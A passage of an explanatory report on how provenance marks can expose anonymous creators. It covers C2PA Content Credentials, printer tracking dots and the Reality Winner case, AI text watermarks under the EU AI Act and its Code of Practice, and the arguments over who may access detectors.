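Content Credentials have not exposed an anonymous maker in any publicly known case. The nearest precedent involves ordinary photo metadata. *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, a presentation Castellanos Rivadeneira gave for WITNESS, uses the example of John McAfee, a software entrepreneur who was in hiding in 2012 when the magazine Vice published a photograph of him. GPS coordinates in the photograph's metadata showed that he was in Guatemala. McAfee did not take the photograph, so the case also shows that metadata can expose people who had no control over the camera or the file.

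The World Privacy Forum cites Ingo Boltz, an election technology expert who tested credentialed photographs during an election observation mission. Boltz concluded that wider adoption would increase "the threat of persecution through metadata", because the metadata can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. This is an informed judgment, but he does not report that anyone was persecuted.

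The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because adoption was still early in 2025 and platforms removed much of the metadata before anyone could read it. A source who loses her job may also never learn which clue identified her.

A name in Content Credentials is harder to disavow than one in the metadata that exposed McAfee. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so a person named in it can plausibly say that someone else added the name. A valid signature weakens this defence because it shows that nobody changed the entry after the software signed it, but it does not show that the entry was true. The World Privacy Forum points to researchers who got C2PA tools to sign forged images and inaccurate timestamps. It also quotes CAWG's warning that an attacker might try to copy a victim's identity assertion into another file, which the system must prevent. An employer or court that treats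 a signed name as proof of authorship could therefore punish the wrong person.

### Whether identity is really optional

C2PA, which wrote the standard, answers these concerns mainly by saying that identity is optional, that people can remove sensitive entries, and that it studied the possible harms in advance. Its 2021 list of safeguards included anonymous signing and the statement that "No sensitive information is required in C2PA workflows". WITNESS (2022) helped shape these protections as co-chair of C2PA's taskforce on harms.

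C2PA went further in version 2.0 of the specification, published in January 2024, and removed identifiable people from the core standard. Since then only hardware or software can sign, which protects people because a manifest that follows the core rules need not contain anyone's name. The standard itself therefore did not require the filmmaker's name.

But it was still possible to add a name. CAWG held its first meeting a month after version 2.0 appeared and had completed its first identity specification by September 2024. A single product can follow both specifications, so users don't see where one ends and the other begins. Adobe's Content Authenticity app, for instance, lets creators attach verified names and social media accounts to their work. It works with LinkedIn's verification service, which relies on outside identity-checking firms such as CLEAR and Persona. Many artists want this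 and know they are attaching their names, but the filmmaker's software attached hers without her choosing it.

C2PA has also softened its promise about control. In an early edition of its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, it wrote that creators and publishers "always have control over whether provenance data is included", and over which pieces. In a later edition, it only "strongly encouraged" software makers to let creators control certain data. The newer wording is probably more honest, since C2PA cannot force companies to offer that choice. Leonard Rosenthol, who chairs C2PA's technical working group, told the World Privacy Forum that anyone who wants to mandate how the standard is used can do so, although C2PA recommends leaving such details out of policy.

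Products also differ in who decides whether an image carries credentials. Cloudflare, which delivers images for many websites, has a setting that preserves Content Credentials and adds to them. When the setting is off, Cloudflare discards any credentials already in the image. This would protect the filmmaker if stills from her clip passed through such a site, but the site's operator makes the decision, perhaps without thinking about her. Adobe's Firefly image generator automatically adds credentials to images it generates entirely. These include the date, the apps and devices used, and the edits. They need not include a name, but Firefly adds them without a separate decision by the user.

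Opting out can also disadvantage users. C2PA tells viewers not to distrust a file merely because it has no credentials, but the World Privacy Forum found that the system treats missing or unrecognised credentials as a break in the file's history, which can count against it. Paquin expects that platforms may one day favour files with a verified origin, much as web users came to trust HTTPS sites over unencrypted ones. Fewer people might then see or believe a video of police violence if the witness left out her credentials to stay safe.

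In January comments on the EU's draft Code of Practice, WITNESS (2026) asked that marks and provenance data contain no personally identifiable information by default. People who want credit could still add their names, but the metadata would not identify someone who never opened the settings.

### What a creator can remove

Redaction, the removal of selected entries from a manifest, works best for a person who knows what the file contains and acts before sharing it. A photographer can remove her GPS coordinates and keep the information about her camera. She cannot redact the record of actions such as crops, colour changes and deletions, because C2PA considers it essential to a file's history. The manifest must also record the redaction, and it may reveal what type of information is missing. An investigator who sees that someone removed a location from a photograph of a prison may reasonably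 suspect that the location mattered.

Removing metadata protects a photographer less if an earlier version of the file is already in a manifest store. C2PA acknowledges that a watermark or fingerprint lookup may then recover the removed information. Adobe runs a public cloud store, which it describes as persistent, to restore metadata that others strip away. In a 2023 pilot, Reuters worked with a camera maker and a research laboratory to sign photographs and register them on a public blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are very hard to delete. Permanent records help a news agency prove that a picture is old and unaltered, but they make it hard for people to remove their information if they later need to. C2PA's harm assessment cites human rights defenders and journalists in Afghanistan who removed content showing their faces and personal details from the internet.

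When the World Privacy Forum finished its technical research in 2025, CAWG's specification mentioned redacting identity assertions, which can name a person, only in two illustrative use cases, one of them about a fictional human rights defender. Redaction seems to suit the rights group, which has trained staff and knows its tools, but it would not have helped the filmmaker, who didn't know her name was in the metadata.

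### What C2PA's own assessment predicted

C2PA deserves credit for examining these dangers early and publishing its findings. Its taskforce adapted a harms framework from Microsoft and a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR, consulted outside groups and rated each possible harm. The ratings in C2PA (2024) are severe, and they still accompanied version 2.4 of the specification.

| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood |
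|---|---|---|
| Accidental disclosure that reduces anonymity | High | High |
| Tracking of people who view content | Moderate | High |
| Broad searches of provenance data, such as by location | High | Moderate |
| Tracing dissidents through manifest stores | High | Low to moderate |

These ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, and much of the supporting evidence comes from other technologies. The assessment of lost anonymity, for example, relies on earlier leaks of ordinary metadata and on the use of phone data to identify people. A photographer therefore can't work out her own chance of exposure from a "high" likelihood rating, but the rating does show that C2PA itself considered accidental disclosure a probable result of using its standard.

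Jacobo Castellanos presented the WITNESS report in Geneva, and *Jacobo Castellanos*, a short Tech Policy Press profile, lists him as co-chair of C2PA's Threats and Harms Task Force. This overlap between C2PA and its critics makes it hard to dismiss the scenarios as a misunderstanding of the standard. It also means that the report and C2PA's assessment are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if two unconnected groups had reached the same view.

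C2PA and WITNESS differ mainly over how much responsibility to leave to software makers. C2PA's guidance asks software makers to obtain clear consent before a tool begins to collect data. C2PA also says that its specification cannot address every harm and that implementers will have to deal with some of them. WITNESS argues that technical standards need binding safeguards around them. Judging by C2PA's own ratings, WITNESS has the better argument about defaults. If accidental disclosure is both severe and likely, it makes little sense to rely on each user to find the right setting.

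Better defaults would not solve the rights group's problem, and version 2.0 may have made it harder for the group to sign its own files instead. Earlier versions let organisations do this without belonging to any trust list. Now a tool must be covered by C2PA's trust list before viewers will treat its signature as trusted, and C2PA admits that this may create barriers for small organisations. Even if the group overcame those barriers and built a private tool, it would be the tool's only user, so the signature would identify it.

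## Printer tracking dots and the tracing of anonymous documents

Content Credentials are too new to have a known victim, but colour laser printers have hidden patterns of tiny yellow dots on their pages since the 1980s. The dots record which machine printed a page and when. Police officers and card collectors have used them, and many accounts also say, on thin evidence, that they led to a whistleblower's arrest.

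### How the dots record a machine and a time

The dots are yellow and less than a millimetre across, which makes them hard to see on white paper. The best-understood version comes from Xerox's DocuColor machines, which print the dots in a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, about an inch by half an inch. The grid repeats over the whole page, so even a torn-off piece may hold a complete copy. The *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains how to read it.

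Seven positions in each column stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the column's value is the sum of the numbers marked with a dot. A column with dots at 64 and 1, for example, has the value 65. Some columns give the date and time. Others give the printer's serial number, two digits at a time, so the number 00654321 takes four columns with the values 00, 65, 43 and 21.

The printer uses the eighth position as a check, adding a dot there whenever the column would otherwise have an even number of dots, so 65 gets one and 21 doesn't. A separate column checks the rows in the same way. If a speck of dirt hides a dot, one row and one column come out even, and the missing dot lies where they cross. This makes the dots much more reliable than a text watermark, which gives only a probability.

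Eight digits, or about 27 bits, can distinguish 100 million printers. That is close to the 30-bit payload that could single out any user of the largest chatbots.

Reading the dots takes little equipment. They look black under blue light, and a magnifying glass helps. Scanning the page without heavy compression and keeping only the blue channel of the image also works, according to ScienceBlogs' *New information about the yellow dots code* (2018). Pages printed in black and white have no dots.

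In *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*, Seth Schoen, the technologist who led EFF's work on the dots, told Tom's Hardware that he could determine from any two pages whether they came from the same printer and which came first. An investigator could therefore link a year's worth of anonymous leaflets to one another before knowing who printed them.

The serial number identifies a person only when combined with other records. *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification* (van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel) says that a licensed laboratory usually extracts the code from the page and sends it to the manufacturer, which looks up the owner in its database. How much this reveals depends on where the printer is. A home printer's serial number leads to one household, but at the San Francisco copy shops where EFF collected its own first samples, it would have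 led an investigator to the shop and then to everybody who had used the machine that day.

### From counterfeit money to a public decoder

In *Tracing Paper*, Anzuoni attributes the dots to Fuji-Xerox, a Japanese-American joint venture that developed them in the mid-1980s. Governments feared that people would use the new colour machines to copy banknotes, and Japan was the first to require traceable codes. No US law required them, but industry insiders reported that American officials had made clear that machines without them might be hard to sell. In a 1998 report, a group of central banks noted that manufacturers would continue to help identify copiers at no extra charge.

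*Privacy worries?*, a 2005 newspaper column, reported that copiers and printers made 56% of counterfeit notes, up from 1% ten years earlier, according to the US Secret Service. This increase explains why the agency, which investigates counterfeiting, wanted the dots. The figure is little help in judging how well the dots worked, since the share rose while many machines were already printing them.

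Most buyers knew nothing about the marks, though Xerox mentioned them in at least one German product sheet, which EFF (2005) quoted in a request for Secret Service records. The wider public learned of them in October 2004, when the Dutch journalist Wilbert de Vries reported that railway police were using them to investigate a gang that forged train tickets. A month later, PC World described the practice in detail, with help from Peter Crean, a senior researcher at Xerox.

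People now knew that the dots existed but not how to read them. EFF asked its supporters to send in test pages. Schoen, an intern named Robert Lee and two volunteers compared the patterns and worked out the code in October 2005. EFF announced the result in *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, and the team put a free decoder online. EFF's lawyer Lee Tien warned that the dots would make it easier for governments to find dissenters, because underground movements that print pamphlets depend on the anonymity of plain paper.

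The Secret Service replied that the dots were "strictly a countermeasure to prevent illegal activity specific to counterfeiting", a statement also quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tech sleuths cracked the mysterious code that turns your printer into a spying tool*. A year earlier, Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the agency, had described their use more broadly, telling PC World that people gained information from the marks only in the case of "a criminal act". The magazine took her to mean counterfeiting, but the phrase also covers leaking a classified report.

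Crean of Xerox similarly told EFF that the company considered each request separately and identified machines only in cases of suspected counterfeit currency, never for pamphlets or letters. These assurances may have been true, but no law held the agency or the company to them, and no outsider could check. In 2008 the EU's justice commissioner warned that such tracking "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights".

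In a much larger study in 2018, computer scientists at the Technical University of Dresden examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers (TU Dresden, *Yellow dots identify printers*, 2018). Sophos reports that they found four pattern formats. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher et al., 2018) explains that the dots matter so much to investigators because they identify the individual machine, whereas other forensic methods look for unintended traces of the printing process and mostly identify only the printer's model.

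The Dresden team also released free software that reads the dots and can obscure them by adding more. Anzuoni, who runs a small press in New York, tried it on pages from two Xerox machines. It decoded neither, although the dots from one machine were plainly visible under ultraviolet light. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* warns that recent colour laser printers probably all print some kind of tracking code, whether or not it consists of yellow dots. A printer owner who finds no dots on a page therefore can't conclude that it is unmarked.

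### Uses beyond counterfeiting

The forged train tickets had already extended the use of the dots beyond counterfeit banknotes. After 2005, anyone with a magnifying glass and an internet connection could read a DocuColor page, so the Secret Service's self-imposed limits no longer determined who used the dots or why. The agency was slow to acknowledge this. According to Snopes, USA Today quoted Pagano in 2008 as saying that the Secret Service was the only US body able to decode the dots.

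Van Beusekom and colleagues soon proposed a new use for the dots. A company that handles many invoices could check whether a regular supplier's pages suddenly came from a different class of printer, which might point to a forgery. Their method measures the distance at which the dot pattern repeats, which varies between classes of printer, without reading the code itself. On 67 test pages, it got the vertical distance right 91% of the time. The dots may therefore reveal what kind of printer someone owns even if nobody outside the industry can decipher the code.

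*Big Brother's Invisible Yellow Dots*, a lawyer's post on the blog The View From LL2, suggests that printer tracking dots could be evidence in disputes over swapped contract pages, threatening notes and misconduct at work. The lawyer searched for a court case in which someone had used the dots as evidence but found none.

The clearest example of a new use for the dots is harmless, since it exposed an apparent fraud. In 2024 collectors paid hundreds of thousands of dollars in total for cards they believed were Pokémon test cards from the 1990s. Kotaku's *Vintage Pokémon Card Collecting World Rocked By A Possible Flood Of Fakes* (2025) reports that one buyer then examined the cards and concluded that many were recent prints. The dots on several cards gave a printing date of June 2024, according to Nintendo Life (2025). Xerox cannot have had this use in mind in the 1980s. The buyer needed no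 permission from the manufacturer or the police to read the dots, and an employer could read the dots on a leaked page in the same way.

### What led the FBI to Reality Winner

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a 25-year-old contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Augusta, Georgia, printed a top-secret report on Russian hacking and mailed it to the news website The Intercept, which published the pages on 5 June. The Justice Department announced her arrest shortly afterwards.

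Readers quickly noticed yellow dots on the published pages. Robert Graham, a security researcher, used EFF's decoder to read the printer's serial number, 29535218, and the printing time, 6:20 a.m. on 9 May 2017. Others got the same result. Defense One's *The Mysterious Printer Code* points out that the date matches the FBI's account of when Winner printed the report, and that the NSA could have matched the serial number to a machine in its offices. The agency could probably have identified her by combining the dots with its own record of who was using that machine at 6:20.

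*Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), an FBI special agent's sworn affidavit, however, describes a different route to Winner and never mentions dots. On 30 May the news outlet contacted the agency about its story and supplied a copy of the report. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency then audited its systems and found that six people had printed the report. Of their desk computers, only Winner's showed e-mail contact with the outlet. On 3 June Garrick spoke to her at home, and she admitted printing the report and mailing it.

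Other court papers contain more clues. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*, Winner's e-mail contact with The Intercept consisted only of her request for a podcast transcript and a confirmation sent in reply. Gizmodo reports that a reporter had also shown the document to another contractor and mentioned that the envelope was postmarked Augusta, and that this contractor informed the government. emptywheel's *Maddow's Forgery and Mistaken Timing* quotes a passage about the searches on the agency's classified system on 9 May that led Winner to the report.

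The claim that the dots caught Winner is nevertheless common. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) says they "helped to sink" her. TU Dresden's announcement says the FBI reportedly identified her by them, and gives the wrong year for the case. Make Tech Easier claims that the dots narrowed the suspects to six. Garrick attributes the list of six to the agency's audit, which needed only the report's title and the print records.

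Someone at the NSA or the FBI may still have read the dots. Garrick notes that his affidavit leaves out some of what he knew, some evidence in the case stayed classified, and The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) urged readers to treat the FBI's story as unproven. Winner later reached a plea deal, which settled her guilt but not how investigators had found her. EFF, which had good reason to want a dramatic example, said the dots may have played no part. The public evidence shows only that the dots could have identified her and that the agency had another way to do it that was sufficient by itself.

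Her case illustrates the risk of print logs more than the risk of tracking dots. Her e-mail asking a news outlet for a podcast transcript was not evidence of a leak by itself, and thousands of government employees may have sent similar e-mails. It became incriminating only because the print log had already narrowed the list of suspects to six.

### How a mark without a name narrows a search

An older case shows that a trace can narrow a search even if it contains no name or number. In 1971 activists raided an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to newspapers. Anzuoni recounts that Xerox helped the FBI establish that the copies came from one of its models, the Xerox 660, and gave it a list of the customers who leased that model. Then the company's leadership decided to stop cooperating. Without more help from Xerox, knowing the model didn't narrow the search enough,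 and the FBI never prosecuted anyone for the raid despite having more than 200 agents on the case.

Similar reasoning applies to the office of 400 people from earlier. Suppose somebody there writes an anonymous memo to a newspaper about a safety report that the company has kept quiet, and a test finds an AI provider's watermark in the memo. Thirty employees use that provider's chatbot. If the author is one of them, the mark cuts the anonymity set from 400 to 30. The usual way to measure such a gain is in bits, where each bit halves the set:

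log₂(400/30) ≈ 3.7 bits

If 300 employees use the chatbot, the watermark rules out only a quarter of the staff, a gain of log₂(400/300), or about 0.4 bits. The same watermark can therefore be a serious threat in an office where few people use AI and of almost no use as a clue in one where most do.

Now the company checks its document system and finds that six people opened the safety report. This narrows the search from 400 people to six, a gain of log₂(400/6), or 6.1 bits, without any watermark. The watermark then limits the search to those of the six who also use the chatbot, including, by assumption, the author. With 30 users in the office, each of the other five has a 29 in 399 chance, about 7%, of also being a user. Most of the time none of them is, which leaves only the author.

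| What the investigator has | People left, on average | Chance that only the author is left |
|---|---|---|
| Mark, 300 users | 300 | None |
| Mark, 30 users | 30 | None |
| Log of six readers | 6 | None |
| Log and mark, 300 users | 4.7 | Less than 0.1% |
| Log and mark, 30 users | 1.4 | 68% |

The calculation assumes that all 400 employees were equally likely suspects at the start, that the log is complete and includes the author, and that the detector is right. It also assumes that people who opened the report are no more likely than others to use the chatbot, which is doubtful because colleagues on one team tend to have the same software. If all six belong to a team that uses the chatbot every day, the mark does not narrow the list of suspects any further than the log already does.

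The weakest assumption is that the company knows who uses the chatbot. A careful whistleblower would be especially likely to use a private account at home. Suppose, using invented figures, that the memo had a 50% chance of testing positive if one of the 30 known users wrote it, and a 5% chance if one of the other 370 employees did, mostly because of private accounts. The known users then have a total weight of 30 × 0.5 = 15, and the others have 370 × 0.05 = 18.5, so the author is slightly more likely to be outside the group of 30. The information gained from the mark, measured as a fall in entropy, drops from 3.7 bits to about 0.7.

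With the list of six, the same uncertainty could cost an innocent person her job. Suppose exactly one of the six is a known user of the chatbot. On the figures above, the probability that she wrote the memo is

0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

The employee known to use the chatbot is the obvious suspect, but there is a one in three chance that she had nothing to do with the memo. An employer who knows only that the memo was written with the chatbot, and that she is the one who uses it, will probably feel much more certain than those odds justify. This reasoning most endangers people who are known to rely on the tool, such as the only member of a team who writes in a second language.

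### How far the comparison with AI marks holds

Yellow printer dots have less in common with watermarks in AI text than opponents of those watermarks sometimes suggest. The dots trace whoever made a copy, while a text watermark traces the tool that generated the words. Winner hadn't written the report she leaked. If its writers had drafted it with a watermarked chatbot, the mark would have pointed to them, and the agency already knew who they were. A text watermark mainly endangers people who write something of their own, such as a complaint to a regulator or an appeal to readers abroad.

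This difference also affects how a newsroom can protect its source. Anzuoni faults The Intercept for giving the agency images of the pages instead of retyping them. Retyping removes dots and creases but leaves a text watermark intact, because the words stay the same. A newspaper that prints a long memo in full therefore publishes the watermark too. Quoting a few sentences, or paraphrasing, leaves too little of the watermark to detect.

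Printer dots carry a number unique to the machine, whereas the watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI describe do not identify a user. The dots would link ten leaflets that a dissident printed on one machine. If she had a chatbot translate ten leaflets, the shared watermark would show at most that the same company's model worked on each, which is true of a vast number of other texts. Payloads and the tool signatures in image files are closer to printer dots in this respect. A text watermark also doesn't record the minute a text was generated, but it does set an earliest date, because a marked text can't be older than the watermark.

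The printer dots were also secret for about twenty years. People printed pamphlets without knowing that the pages carried a serial number, and in 2005 the numbers on those old pages became readable. AI companies have announced their marks, so a whistleblower who has heard of them can write a memo herself or use another tool. This is an improvement, though it does little for someone who can't write acceptable English without a chatbot.

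Text watermarks also differ from printer dots in using a secret key. The dots were protected only by outsiders' ignorance of the code, and once EFF's volunteers had worked it out, the Secret Service, a foreign government and a card collector could all read the same page. People without the key can't read a text watermark even after its designers publish the method. The provider controls who can test for it, at least until a law or court order requires it to give others access. This puts AI companies in roughly the same position as Xerox in 1971, when the people who had copied the FBI's files were safe as long as Xerox kept refusing to help. By the 1990s, manufacturers were routinely identifying copiers for the authorities.

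The most direct parallel between printer dots and AI marks is the weakness of promises about purpose. The Secret Service named a narrow purpose for the dots, and using them to trace a pamphlet would clearly have gone beyond it. AI marks have the much broader purpose of letting people find out whether AI helped make something, so an employer who tests an anonymous memo is using the watermark as intended. The harm comes from what the employer then does with a list of six possible authors, which a promise to use the mark only for detecting AI would not prevent.

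## Which laws require marks and who may read them

Governments quietly pressured printer makers to add tracking dots, and no US law required the dots or limited their use. AI companies mark text because an EU law requires it, and a public code sets out who should be able to test for the marks.

### The duty to mark and the exception for editing

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name. They must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video so that others can detect that AI generated or altered the content. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that companies outside the EU have the same duty if people use the output inside it. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide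 turnover. Providers of systems that came onto the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The duty does not require anyone to record who requested the content.

Light editing is exempt. *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* excludes systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter what they receive. A European Commission press release gives spelling and grammar correction as examples. Before the final guidelines came out in July, the law firm Sidley counted translations and summaries among the outputs that need a mark.

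On that reading, the Act doesn't require a mark if the woman in the earlier example writes her letter in English and has a model correct her grammar, but it does if she writes in Portuguese and has the model translate. In the EU, Anthropic therefore could not legally drop the strong mark from her translation out of consideration for second-language writers.

The law is less clear when she asks the model to make her English sound natural. Sidley describes the exception as covering changes that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. Keeping her meaning may not be enough to qualify, because a good translation also keeps the meaning, and Sidley says translations need a mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples of changes that qualify and changes that don't. Whether a chatbot's rewrite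 qualifies depends on how much it changes.

### When readers must see a label

Article 50(4) puts a separate duty on deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. If they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public about a matter of public interest, they must label it visibly. The Commission's list of such matters includes politics, public administration, law enforcement, fundamental rights and public health, which covers most of what a dissident or a human rights group would write about.

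Text needs no label if a person or organisation is legally responsible for publishing it and either someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor has real control over it. A spelling check doesn't count as review. News organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026).

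A rights group that translates a report with Claude and has an editor check its substance can therefore publish it without a label. A whistleblower who sends a complaint to a regulator doesn't have to label it either, because she hasn't published it. An exile who posts about her former government in her spare time is also exempt because the Act excludes personal use, but a regular income from a newsletter could make her a deployer.

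She could then avoid the label only if somebody took legal responsibility for the text, which is awkward for a pseudonymous writer. The Commission does not say in its explanation that this person's name must be public. But the law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that an undocumented review is hard to rely on if anyone asks about it. The documentation would be another record that could expose her.

None of these exceptions removes the watermark, because the model adds it while writing, before anyone knows whether the text will be published. Stan points out that, oddly, an article written entirely by AI can appear without a label if a named person signs it off, while an email that Claude only proofread gets a hidden mark. Readers of the rights group's report would see no label, but an organisation with a detector could still find the watermark.

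### What signatories of the Code promise

Article 50 gives little detail on how to mark text or who should have a detector. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) supplies it. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission accepts the Code as a way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

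The Code uses "will" for binding commitments and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. The commitment to watermark text of more than 200 tokens is binding. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers.

Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs normally need both a watermark and signed metadata. If a whistleblower has a chatbot produce a complaint as a PDF, the file may therefore contain a signed record of when the chatbot made it. Copying the words into an email leaves out that record but keeps the watermark.

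The Code does not require a user's name or account number in any mark. It encourages signatories to add details such as the AI system, the company and the time, and to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks to include it. This only partly meets WITNESS's request for marks without personal information by default, because the recommendation is optional. EU data protection law applies whether or not signatories follow it.

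Signatories to the Code make a binding commitment that if a watermark contains additional information, they will include it in the test result. This gives some protection against a hidden payload, because a provider that secretly put user numbers into its watermark would have to show them to everyone who ran a test or else break the Code. It also makes OpenAI's statement that its detector doesn't identify users more reassuring. If OpenAI keeps to the Code and its detector never displays a user number, then its watermark doesn't contain one. However, the commitment would make an openly declared payload more dangerous, since every organisation with a detector would see it.

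Signatories may also keep a searchable log of what their models produce. The Code limits these logs to outputs, gives users control over what the provider stores and for how long, and mentions the protection of journalists' sources. It also states that signatories make no general commitment to retain prompts.

Signatories also commit to forbidding users from intentionally removing metadata marks, which could harm people who need anonymity. The exceptions cover "legitimate processing", such as security audits and research, but don't mention protecting a source. A filmmaker who blurs faces with an AI tool and then removes the file's metadata marks could therefore break the tool's terms of use, unless the company interprets the exception broadly.

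The Code also requires old marks to stay readable. A signatory can replace its detector only with one that still recognises earlier marks, and a company that closes must hand its detector to the authorities. This helps fact-checkers who examine old material, but it also means a whistleblower can't expect the watermark in her memo to become unreadable after a few years.

### Where companies go further than the law

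Anthropic marks text from its supported models wherever it offers Claude, and Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn the marks off. The Act exempts proofreading, but proofread text is marked too because, as Stan explains, watermarking at the level of the model can't separate a full draft from a corrected comma. The Code encourages model-level watermarking because it makes compliance easier for businesses that build on somebody else's model, even though it makes the exemption harder to apply.

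OpenAI chose a narrower approach. Rijo reports that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex were to mark text only for eligible users in the EU, starting within weeks of the October announcement. Businesses anywhere that build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default. According to Barnes & Thornburg, a company that sells a translation app under its own name probably counts as the provider under the law, so it would have to ensure that its EU users' translations carry a mark.

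Marking text only for EU users may not be enough. If someone in Toronto has ChatGPT translate an article for a magazine in Paris, the magazine's readers arguably use that output in the EU. Anthropic avoids this problem by marking text worldwide.

OpenAI's approach leaves more people's text unmarked, but it makes each mark more revealing. Suppose a government is looking for a pseudonymous author among 2,000 exiles, 500 of whom live in the EU, and manages to have an article tested. If the test finds OpenAI's watermark, the author is probably one of the 500, unless they used an app elsewhere that had switched the mark on. The government gains log₂(2,000/500), or 2 bits, of information about who the author is. A Claude watermark would reveal almost nothing about where the author lives. OpenAI's policy is therefore better for exiles outside the EU, but an exile in Berlin would be safer if OpenAI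 marked everyone's text.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the EU rules. According to Barnes & Thornburg, it applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users, wherever those users are. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Anda Bologa, a researcher writing for the policy centre CEPA, adds that large providers must embed information about origin in AI-generated images, video and audio and offer a tool to detect it. The law does not cover text, and the United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI content.

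| Place | AI output covered | Is text covered? | Form of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Text, images, audio, video | Yes | Machine-readable mark, plus visible labels on deepfakes and some published text |
| California | Images, audio, video | No | Information about origin embedded in the content |
| China | Text, images, audio, video | Yes | Visible and hidden labels |

California's law makes sense if the main worry is deception by fake recordings and pictures. Bologa argues that such fakes mislead because people believe the event happened, whereas a mark on text may reveal only that the writer needed help with English. The law leaves out text, which spares whistleblowers, second-language writers and many disabled writers most of the harm from marking but does nothing about machine-written scams.

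China requires much more, including visible labels. Anyone who reads a translated appeal, including an employer or official, can see without a detector that it went through an AI system, so restricting access to detectors would protect nobody. Records of who generated what would be far more dangerous to a dissident than the label, but CEPA's brief comparison does not cover whether Chinese or Californian providers must keep them.

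### Who can test a text

The Code requires signatories to offer detectors free of charge, and to open them to the public if the public may come across the content. But because text watermarks are less reliable, signatories may restrict their detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. This restriction may last only until better methods exist.

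| Mark | Who can test for it in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Content Credentials from Claude | Anyone |
| Claude's text watermark | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI's image and audio marks | Anyone |
| OpenAI's text watermark | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |

OpenAI says its public check for images and audio does not identify who created the content. The company keeps its text detector off the open web because of possible misses and false positives. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 scheme started OpenAI's work on watermarks, was pleased that the EU law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detector.

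Anthropic's examples of eligible organisations are much the same as the Code's, but it also admits selected businesses that have to check marks on their own Claude output. A business could use that access to test a leaked memo for marks. If an employee wrote the memo on a company account, the business could argue that it was the company's own output.

Anthropic's examples specify civil society groups in the EU but put no such limit on law enforcement. A rights group outside the EU would apparently not qualify, while the wording doesn't exclude police from the same country. This doesn't show that Anthropic would admit a police force from an authoritarian country. Sidley also notes that, under the Act, AI systems authorised by law for criminal investigations need not mark their own output.

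Testing will become easier in 2027. By 2 February, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example by passing a query on to several providers or building a shared detector. But using several detectors also makes a false flag more likely. If five providers each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given unmarked text is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

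The Code also allows a "signpost", a publicly readable signal in the content that shows which provider's detector to use. This would reveal the tool to anyone who looked. In the office of 400 people, the employer needed only the tool's name to narrow the suspects to 30, so a signpost in text could remove most of the protection that restricted detectors give a whistleblower. The Code calls for safeguards against misuse but does not specify them.

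### Restricted or public detectors

The best argument for restricting access to detectors is that fewer people would run tests out of idle suspicion. If clients tested every article with a 1% false-positive rate, a freelance journalist who never uses AI and sells 50 articles a year would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag each year. She might lose the client without hearing why. Restricted access also makes it harder for an employer to run a detector on an anonymous complaint.

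Restricting access does little to protect people from the institutions that can do the most damage with a positive result. Police forces and universities can apply for access but students and suspects can't, so a student cannot repeat the test, try it on her earlier essays or find out whether proofreading alone would have caused a positive result.

Under the Code, whoever runs a test can download a signed result that includes the time and a hash of the text. The student could use this file to confirm that the university tested the same text she handed in, but the university need not give it to her, and it need not contain the score. ArentFox Schiff notes that a watermark could become evidence in a dispute over authorship, and the side without a detector might then need to find an expert who has one.

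Public access would also let a whistleblower test her memo before sending it and rewrite it until the detector found nothing. A fraudster could do the same, which gives providers a good reason to hesitate. Any test could also leave a trace. The Code requires providers to delete submitted text immediately, but they may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. Such a log might record use of the detector from the whistleblower's network address the day before a leak.

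As long as text detectors miss or wrongly flag this many texts, restricting the detectors seems the less harmful option for the people most at risk. That judgment depends on accused people being able to see the result and have someone independent repeat the test, and the Code guarantees neither.

### Account and chat records

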